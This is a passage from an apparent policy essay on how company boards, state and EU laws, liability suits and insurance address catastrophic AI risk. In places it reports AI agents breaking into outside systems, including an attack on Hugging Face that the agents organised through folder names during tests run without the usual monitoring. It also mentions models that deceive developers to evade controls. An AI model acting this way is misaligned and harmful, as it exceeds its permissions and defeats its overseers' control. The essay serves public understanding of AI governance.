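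*Unmitigated?* (Saeri and colleagues) measured agreement on whether a passage acknowledged any risk, and reports a kappa of 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a person, but only 0.43 to 0.72 between two people. The model was therefore at least as consistent as a human reader. But a kappa of 0.43 between people suggests that the definition of an acknowledgement left plenty of room for judgement. The gap between fraud (29 per cent) and privacy (26 per cent) could easily be noise, but mislabelling could not plausibly explain the gap between 41 companies and two.

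### Where the studies agree

All three studies find that most warnings about AI concern familiar business problems. Most of the warnings were vague in the two studies that assessed quality, and the two that looked for dangerous capabilities found almost no mention of them. The British study couldn't have detected warnings of catastrophe directly, because none of its ten categories covers mass harm or loss of control. The closest category, national security, appeared in 2.7 per cent of reports in 2025. However, when the researchers had a model label 96 risk passages without preset categories, no new themes emerged. Warnings of catastrophe are therefore probably rare in British reports too.

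Some of the apparent agreement between the two studies is accidental. Among the world's 100 largest companies, 68 per cent mentioned at least one AI risk, as did 68.6 per cent of reports from the FTSE 100, Britain's largest listed companies. But the British figure counts the fear of being outpaced by competitors, which is not among the 24 risks in *Unmitigated?*. The studies also use "competitive" in nearly opposite senses. More than a quarter of British reports in 2025 warned that AI could hurt the company's competitive position or strategy, but none of the world's 100 largest companies acknowledged that competition itself might make AI less safe.

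### What directors say

Directors spend time on AI. *Directors Speak!* (Morrison, 2026) reports a survey of more than 200 American directors in autumn 2025, who each chose three topics for their next board meeting. AI and other digital matters came second, with 44 per cent, just behind strategic planning. Only 1 per cent chose environmental sustainability, despite a decade of climate disclosure. Only 1 per cent chose risks from suppliers and other third parties, although companies that use AI often depend on a supplier's model. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), a global survey of 772 people, found that about a quarter of boards discussed AI at every meeting.

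PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) asked about 600 directors of listed American companies to choose up to three AI risks that concerned them most. Cybersecurity, privacy and intellectual property, which PwC combined in one answer, came first with 69 per cent, followed by heavy investment without clear returns (44 per cent) and people relying too much on AI (35 per cent). Ruiz (2026), in the insurance broker WTW's *Global Directors’ and Officers’ Survey Report 2026*, attributes the rise of AI risk on board agendas to errors, fraud and weak governance.

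Directors surveyed by the accounting firm BDO expect their biggest challenge to be keeping pace with AI and other new technology (Jaeger, 2026, *BDO 2026 Board Survey*). Keeping pace could mean anything from choosing software to preparing for a disaster.

Catastrophic harm appears in none of these headline results, but this is weak evidence that directors have considered and dismissed it. A director limited to three concerns might well pick hackers and wasted money and still believe that AI could one day kill a great many people. It would be more informative to ask directors whether their board had ever discussed an AI accident that killed people outside the company, and what it decided.

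Many boards would struggle with that discussion. In PwC's survey, 71 per cent of directors said their board needed stronger AI skills. But only 27 per cent considered specialised expertise, in AI or any other field, very important when choosing the next director, compared with 81 per cent for fit with the board's culture. *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI* (Cohn, 2026) reports that these committees are also taking on more oversight of AI before they are fully ready for it.

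### What disclosure reveals about practice

A company that is silent about AI risk may still have acted on it. Saeri and colleagues invited companies to correct the record, but only 16 of the 173 that received the invitation replied.

Companies' disclosures are often hard to interpret. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one measure to reduce AI risk but only 68 acknowledged any such risk, so at least three reported measures without acknowledging a risk. The others seldom explained which measure was meant to address which risk, so readers couldn't judge whether the measures were adequate. The voluntary reporting framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process has the same gap. Companies using its latest version, from May 2026, are still not asked to match their precautions to the risks they face.

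Jaworski and Sutton suggest several reasons for vague warnings. Annual reports may encourage cautious language. Companies may not yet have worked out how to manage AI risk, or may mention it mainly to show regulators that they are aware of it. They may also fear that a specific warning will be used against them in court. A regulator with access to internal risk registers could help to distinguish between these explanations. The registers should be much more specific than the published reports if lawyers are removing the detail, but also vague if the company has no detailed plan.

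Annual reports are even less useful for finding out what has already gone wrong. Of the 9,821 British reports, only four described an incident that AI had caused. But most executives in IBM's survey said an AI incident had reached their senior leaders within a year. IBM defined incidents loosely, but companies probably still deal with many AI failures that they never mention to investors.

### Where companies stand on the five levels

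The evidence suggests that AI developers and deployers differ widely in how far they recognise catastrophic risk. The table covers only this kind of risk, and separates the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) from other large companies that build general-purpose models.

| Level | Leading developers | Other large developers | Ordinary deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Yes, in safety frameworks | A few | Almost never |
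| Owned | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI | No evidence in these studies | No, though many have an executive for AI in general |
| Funded | Yes, but not always as promised | No evidence in these studies | No evidence |
| Reported | Yes, in varying detail | A few | Almost never |
| Binding on decisions | Sometimes | No evidence in these studies | No evidence |

The leading developers fairly clearly reach the fourth level through their safety frameworks and, in Anthropic's case, its risk reports. Anthropic's scaling officer and OpenAI's board committee count as owners of the risk. Funding is less secure, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found.

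Companies reach the fifth level only sometimes, as when Anthropic delayed Mythos and when OpenAI says it held back a training run. The companies supplied most of the evidence for these decisions, and nothing forced them to decide as they did. Their recognition of the risk is real, but it depends on the current executives' judgement, so new executives or a difficult year could end it.

Most other large developers have barely reached the first level in public. Apart from Google's owner, 12 of the 100 largest companies built general-purpose models. Three of the 12 acknowledged dangerous capabilities, and one acknowledged misalignment. Some may do more internally, and these counts exclude model cards, which might show more acknowledgment. But a company that tested seriously for such dangers would have little reason to omit them from every policy it publishes.

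Deployers have mostly not reached the first level. Of the 200 companies sampled, 185 didn't build general-purpose models, and none of those acknowledged dangerous capabilities or misalignment. Many deployers have reached the second or even the fourth level for AI risk in general, because they have an executive responsible for it and mention it in their annual reports. The risks these executives handle probably include leaked data and biased hiring software.

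This is defensible for most deployers. A shop that uses AI to forecast demand doesn't need a plan for a model that escapes human control, just as a hotel can leave vaccines to the government. The low figures are more worrying for companies whose failure would hurt many other people. In Britain in 2025, 112 of 140 energy companies' reports mentioned no risk from AI. Few of them mentioned using AI either, so some may have had little to report. That explanation doesn't fit companies that run data infrastructure, because 11 of their 20 reports described using AI but only two mentioned any risk from it. Twenty reports are too few for a firm conclusion, but a regulator could find out more by asking those companies which of their systems an AI model can already switch off.

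## Law, liability and insurance as routes to the board

A regulator can demand an answer to that question only if a law gives it the power. Three American states and the European Union now have laws aimed partly at catastrophic AI risk. Directors may also have to deal with it because shareholders can sue them for poor oversight, victims or governments can sue the company, or an insurer refuses to cover the risk.

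### What the American states require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three put their heaviest duties on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer that trained an equally capable model with less computing power would avoid those duties. California's legislators seem to have expected this, because they told a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

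SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it will apply and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover models that only the developer's own staff use. The developer sends summaries of its assessments of those models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the office keeps them confidential.

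Staff who handle critical safety risks must have an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company. Officers and directors must see these reports, with the company's responses, at least once a quarter. This is the only specific role for directors, and none of them has to sign the framework. American rules on company accounts place much more responsibility on individuals. Since 2002, chief executives and finance directors have had to certify their company's accounts themselves, and they can go to prison if they knowingly certify false ones.

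The fines under California's SB 53 are small. The California Assembly committee's analysis shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every 18 hours. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois bill gave private parties no right to sue either.

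SB 53 also fines a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. This gives developers a reason to promise less, and they can weaken a framework at any time if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework. One would expect that under such a rule, though Amodei gave flexibility as the reason.

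Illinois has the strictest outside check. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal compliance controls work. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models, and its report must explain each failure to comply. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

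However, the auditor does not have to decide whether the models are safe, so Michael Power's doubts about audits apply here too. A developer could follow a weak framework perfectly and get an excellent report. There may also be too few qualified auditors. Another California Assembly analysis explains that an earlier draft of the state's bill delayed audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, while Illinois has allowed two years less.

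It is too early to know whether these laws change what developers do. California's emergency office must publish its first anonymised summary of serious incidents in 2027. Experience with disclosure of the Year 2000 problem and data breaches suggests that companies will change their reports faster than their conduct.

The state laws could also lose their force. The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. For now, the three laws work as a national standard because developers offer the same models in every state, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

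### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act covers more models and allows much larger fines. Companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in the EU must assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

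Signatories to that chapter must assess the dangers of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They send the Commission's AI Office their framework and a report on each model, and in most cases they must bring in independent evaluators. The code is also more specific than SB 53 about who is responsible inside the company. A company can meet the code's oversight requirement by, for example, having a board committee oversee systemic risk and senior executives manage it, and giving both enough staff, money and computing power.

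| Law | Independent check | Time allowed to report serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | none required | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | none required | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | annual audit from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act and code | outside evaluators in most cases | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

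For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, as much as 1,500 violations would cost in California. Finance directors would probably notice a fine that large. But the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models only since August 2026, and nobody yet knows how willing it will be to fine an American company heavily over a harm that has not happened.

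### What the White House accord asks of boards

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

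1. controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks that those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

This arrangement is close to the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, with an outside auditor added. It places greater demands on boards than SB 53 does. But the committee's listed duties don't include approving or delaying a launch, and the auditors report to the company's own directors rather than to a regulator.

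The White House AI safety accord is not legally binding. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the accord's four layers into law "over time". Deutscher (2026) writes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the immediate effect may be small because the companies already followed several of the practices.

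A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission could in principle act against a company that lacks the AI auditor it promised, as it did against companies that broke their privacy policies. An administration that prefers self-policing is unlikely to bring such a case, but a later one might. The new committee will also keep minutes, which shareholders' lawyers could use as evidence that directors knew about a danger.

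### When directors must pay attention

American courts rarely hold directors liable for bad decisions, even disastrous ones, if the directors were honest and reasonably informed. The duty of oversight is a narrow exception. It is called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case in Delaware, whose corporate law governs Anthropic, OpenAI and most other large American companies.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors breach their duty of oversight if they completely fail to set up any system for reporting and control, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore the information it produces. In either case, shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness, which is why such claims usually fail.

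*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it somewhat easier to sue directors for failing to oversee safety. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the minutes of board meetings showed no regular discussion of food safety, and no board committee was responsible for it. Blue Bell argued that it had to meet government food safety rules and that inspectors visited its factories. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that this did not show that the board itself had overseen food safety. The court held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

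In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular way of hearing about it from managers. According to the complaint, directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Boeing's case settled for $237.5 million and Blue Bell's for $60 million.

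Both courts ruled at an early stage, when judges assume that the shareholders' allegations are true, so neither found any director liable. Insurers also paid the Boeing settlement, which reduced the personal threat to directors. Companies' lawyers now advise directors to identify their most important safety risks, assign them to a committee and record the discussions, which is better evidence that such suits affect boards. These practices are the fourth level of recognition, in which information about a risk regularly reaches the board.

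### Whether catastrophic AI risk is central to the business

AI safety is probably central to Anthropic's and OpenAI's businesses. Each depends on a single kind of product, as Blue Bell did, and Anthropic's prospectus warned investors about serious accidents. A director of either company could hardly argue that nobody had mentioned the danger. Google's owner, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising, so its directors could argue that AI safety is less central. That would not be a strong defence, because Boeing also had several lines of business.

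A deployer's central risks are normally the ones it had before it used AI. A hospital has to protect patients, and a grid operator has to keep the power on. If the grid operator lets a model control its switches, the model becomes one more possible cause of a blackout, so directors should ask about it. They would not need a separate system for monitoring risks to civilisation. An online clothes shop that uses a chatbot is even further from the facts in *Marchand*.

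A larger obstacle is that the successful claims have mostly involved companies that broke the law or had clear legal duties to keep people safe. In the SolarWinds case, for example, Russian hackers put malicious code into the company's software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The board committee responsible for computer security had not reported on it to the full board for more than two years. In 2022 a Delaware judge accepted that security was central to the company but dismissed the claim, because the directors had not acted in bad faith or allowed the company to break the law.

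The new state laws could therefore matter more than their fines suggest. A developer that ignored its published framework might owe California $1 million. But if its directors knew and did nothing, shareholders could sue them for a much larger loss, such as the fall in the company's value after an accident. Nobody has tested this combination of state law and shareholder suit in court.

Directors also have to know about a warning before they can consciously ignore it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. If those warnings never reached the board, the directors could face the first kind of claim, that they had no proper reporting system, although OpenAI already had a board safety committee.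 The quarterly reports that SB 53 requires could make it harder for future directors to say they didn't know.

The duty also does not extend to the decision itself. Suppose that a safety committee tells the board that a new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the directors debate the risk honestly, break no law and approve the launch. A *Caremark* claim would probably fail, because the board had a reporting system and paid attention to it.

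### California's suit against OpenAI

Lawsuits by outsiders can make a company pay for harm to others. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A state can bring such a case even if the victim does not want to sue, which matters here because Hugging Face's chief executive had praised OpenAI's help with the investigation.

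OpenAI could reply that nobody expected agents to use folder names to organise an attack. In ordinary negligence cases, however, a defendant usually needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May but ran the tests without the usual monitoring. The small amount of measurable damage could help OpenAI more, if the court has to decide what the break-in cost anyone.

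SB 53 would be an awkward basis for such a claim. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" covers deaths and injuries, harm that meets the law's threshold for catastrophe, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The first big test of developers' liability may therefore depend mostly on older, more general law.

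Liability reaches directors through the company's accounts. Lawyers estimate what a claim might cost, auditors ask whether the company has set aside enough money, and the board must approve any large settlement. New European Union rules treat software as a product, so a person injured by a defect can claim without proving that the maker was careless. The rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

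Liability works best when the cause of the harm can be identified and the company responsible can afford the damages. If a criminal uses one developer's model to plan an attack and another's to carry it out, a court may struggle to decide how much of the harm each company caused. Even if it can decide, it can't collect more than a company owns, which Shavell called the judgment-proof problem.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed an answer to the judgment-proof problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a developer causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the part of the larger risk that no court could ever collect. In simplified form, the extra award is

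p × (D − V) ÷ q

where p is the chance of a catastrophe, D is its damage, V is what the developer could pay, and q is the chance of a smaller incident that reveals the same danger.

Suppose a developer could pay at most $100 billion, and its model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1.1 trillion in damage. The developer could not pay the remaining $1 trillion, so it can ignore an expected loss of $1 billion. If the same model has a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller incident that reveals the risk, the extra award after such an incident would be $10 billion. The developer would then face the whole expected loss in advance, while it still had the money to pay.

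The break-in at Hugging Face is the sort of incident Weil had in mind, but American courts would find the award hard to justify. If the small incident did $50 million of damage, $10 billion would be 200 times as much, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. Punitive damages also normally require malicious or reckless conduct. Legislators could remove these legal obstacles, but someone would still need a reliable estimate of p, and experts disagree about it enormously.

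### Pricing a risk with no loss record

Insurance can turn a possible disaster into a yearly bill. A car insurer knows how often drivers crash and what repairs cost, so it can calculate the average loss, add its expenses and a margin, and charge careless drivers more. If insurers could do the same for AI, a safer developer would pay a lower premium each year.

An insurer has no such record for AI catastrophes. Suppose that an industry has operated for ten years without a disaster, and that the chance of one is the same each year. The highest annual chance that would still give at least a 5 per cent probability of ten clean years is

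1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

The record is therefore consistent with any annual probability between zero and about 26 per cent, so the average yearly loss on $10 billion of cover could be anywhere between zero and $2.6 billion. Insurers could narrow the range with tests and expert judgement, as they do for satellites, but AI models' abilities change much faster than satellites do.

Losses are also harder to insure when they hit many clients at once. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million in a year, expects claims of $100 million. If the failures are independent, claims will rarely exceed $200 million. If all the clients rely on the same AI model and fail together, expected claims are still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of owing $10 billion. It would need far more capital and would have to charge clients for it.

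Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. W. R. Berkley went further in 2025, drafting an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that protect directors and officers personally. A director who learns at renewal that the policy no longer covers claims about AI has a strong reason to ask what the company is doing with AI. Exclusions may therefore get the attention of deployers' boards sooner than any of the statutes, which mostly don't apply to deployers.

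Other companies sell AI cover. The start-up AIUC combines insurance for AI agents with a standard for auditing them. Deutscher reports that AIUC developed the standard with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives at large American firms. Such policies suit cases like a chatbot giving a customer wrong advice, but they are far too small for a catastrophe. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

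Anthropic warns in its prospectus, Nolan reports, that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The figures support the warning. The broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had about $735 billion of capital in mid-2025, which they also need for hurricanes and earthquakes. A loss of $100 billion would take about 14 per cent of it. A million deaths, at the $13 million per life that American agencies use, would cost almost 18 times the total.

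Insurance may not make companies safer. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who buy and sell liability insurance for directors, and reported in *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) that the insurers did almost nothing to monitor how boards behaved. Insurers have been more demanding about computer security. After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many refused to cover companies that did not require a second proof of identity at login. But they did so only after paying many claims and seeing which precaution would have helped, and an insurer of catastrophes can't learn that way.

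### Compulsory cover and the nuclear pools

Nuclear power had the same difficulty in the 1950s, when insurers had no record of reactor accidents and would not offer enough cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and the present version has two layers. Each nuclear site buys $500 million of cover from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must each contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, the two layers provide

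$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.158 billion = $15.5 billion

before a small surcharge. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what else to do for the victims.

The second layer gives each operator a reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants. That helps to explain why American operators cooperate through the institute they set up after Three Mile Island, though fear of losing public support was probably a stronger motive. The pool paid about $71 million over that accident, so the arrangement has never had to cover losses near its limit. In Japan, the owner of the Fukushima plant had to carry ¥120 billion of cover, but compensation for the 2011 accident has passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much. The company could pay it only with government support.

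Cristian Trout recommended a similar system for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers of the most advanced models would have to carry insurance and would be liable, up to a limit, for catastrophic incidents even if they had not been careless. Trout expects insurers to study the causes of possible accidents and press for stricter rules, as they did for nuclear power. Weil also wants compulsory insurance, but he wants developers to pay for harm above Trout's limit too.

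A nuclear-style pool would be harder to run for AI. If six developers had to provide $15.5 billion between them, each would owe about $2.6 billion, which Anthropic at least could afford. But inspectors can check a reactor for known faults such as cracked pipes, whereas nobody knows how to check a model reliably for hidden goals. Developers would also have to show their research to direct competitors. A cap of $15.5 billion would also give a developer no financial reason to keep a $20 billion accident from becoming a $10 trillion one.

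The state could be the insurer of last resort and charge developers for the cover. One advantage it has over private insurers is that it can order a developer to stop. But it would subsidise the risk if it charged too little, and it would be under pressure to undercharge an industry it wanted to promote.

### Whether companies can govern the risk themselves

The Trump administration is the most powerful supporter of corporate self-government. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. At the signing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the business case that "safety is how trust is earned." Supporters can also point out that developers know more about their models than any official does, and can change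 a test in a week, while a legislature might take two years.

Dario Amodei signed the same accord but called it only "a start". The argument for outside control is that even a careful developer has to compete with careless ones. The table illustrates this with invented profits, in billions of dollars, for two developers that can each either finish their safety work or release a model early. The first figure in each pair is developer A's profit.

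| | B finishes the work | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes the work | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| A releases early | 14, 4 | 6, 6 |

Developers A and B each earn more by releasing early, whatever the other does. Both therefore release early and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had waited. Better directors wouldn't solve this, because each board is already making its most profitable choice. A $5 billion fine for early release would change both developers' decisions, but a $1 million fine would not, and neither would the EU's maximum, which is $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover.

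The best reply from the other side is that the profits in the table leave out accidents. If an early release added a one-in-300 chance of destroying a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its share sale, the expected loss to shareholders would be $5 billion, as much as the fine that would change the decision. A board that believed this would wait, even without a law. The disagreement is therefore partly about how likely an accident is and how much of the cost would fall on the developer. A company that thinks the chance is one in 10,000 will release early, and the people who might die have no say in that estimate.

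Experience with boards that tried to overrule executives is limited but discouraging. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, which had no duty to maximise profit, dismissed Sam Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, many with an offer from Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The directors had not explained their decision well, and it was not clearly about safety. Still, they had full legal authority over the company but could not sustain the decision, because a competitor was ready to hire the staff.

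Outside control also has weaknesses. A state law can't bind a developer in another country, and a strict national law might help foreign competitors. Officials can be wrong or too close to the industry, and they depend on companies for most of their information. California's legislators acknowledged some of these limits in SB 53, which states that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Illinois's auditors will likewise need good internal records.

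Most critics of self-regulation would keep the accord's four layers but change who can enforce them. The dispute is sharpest over the fourth layer, which requires a board committee that hears of a serious danger to make sure the company fixes it. If the directors decide they can't wait because a competitor is too close behind, nobody outside the company can make them.
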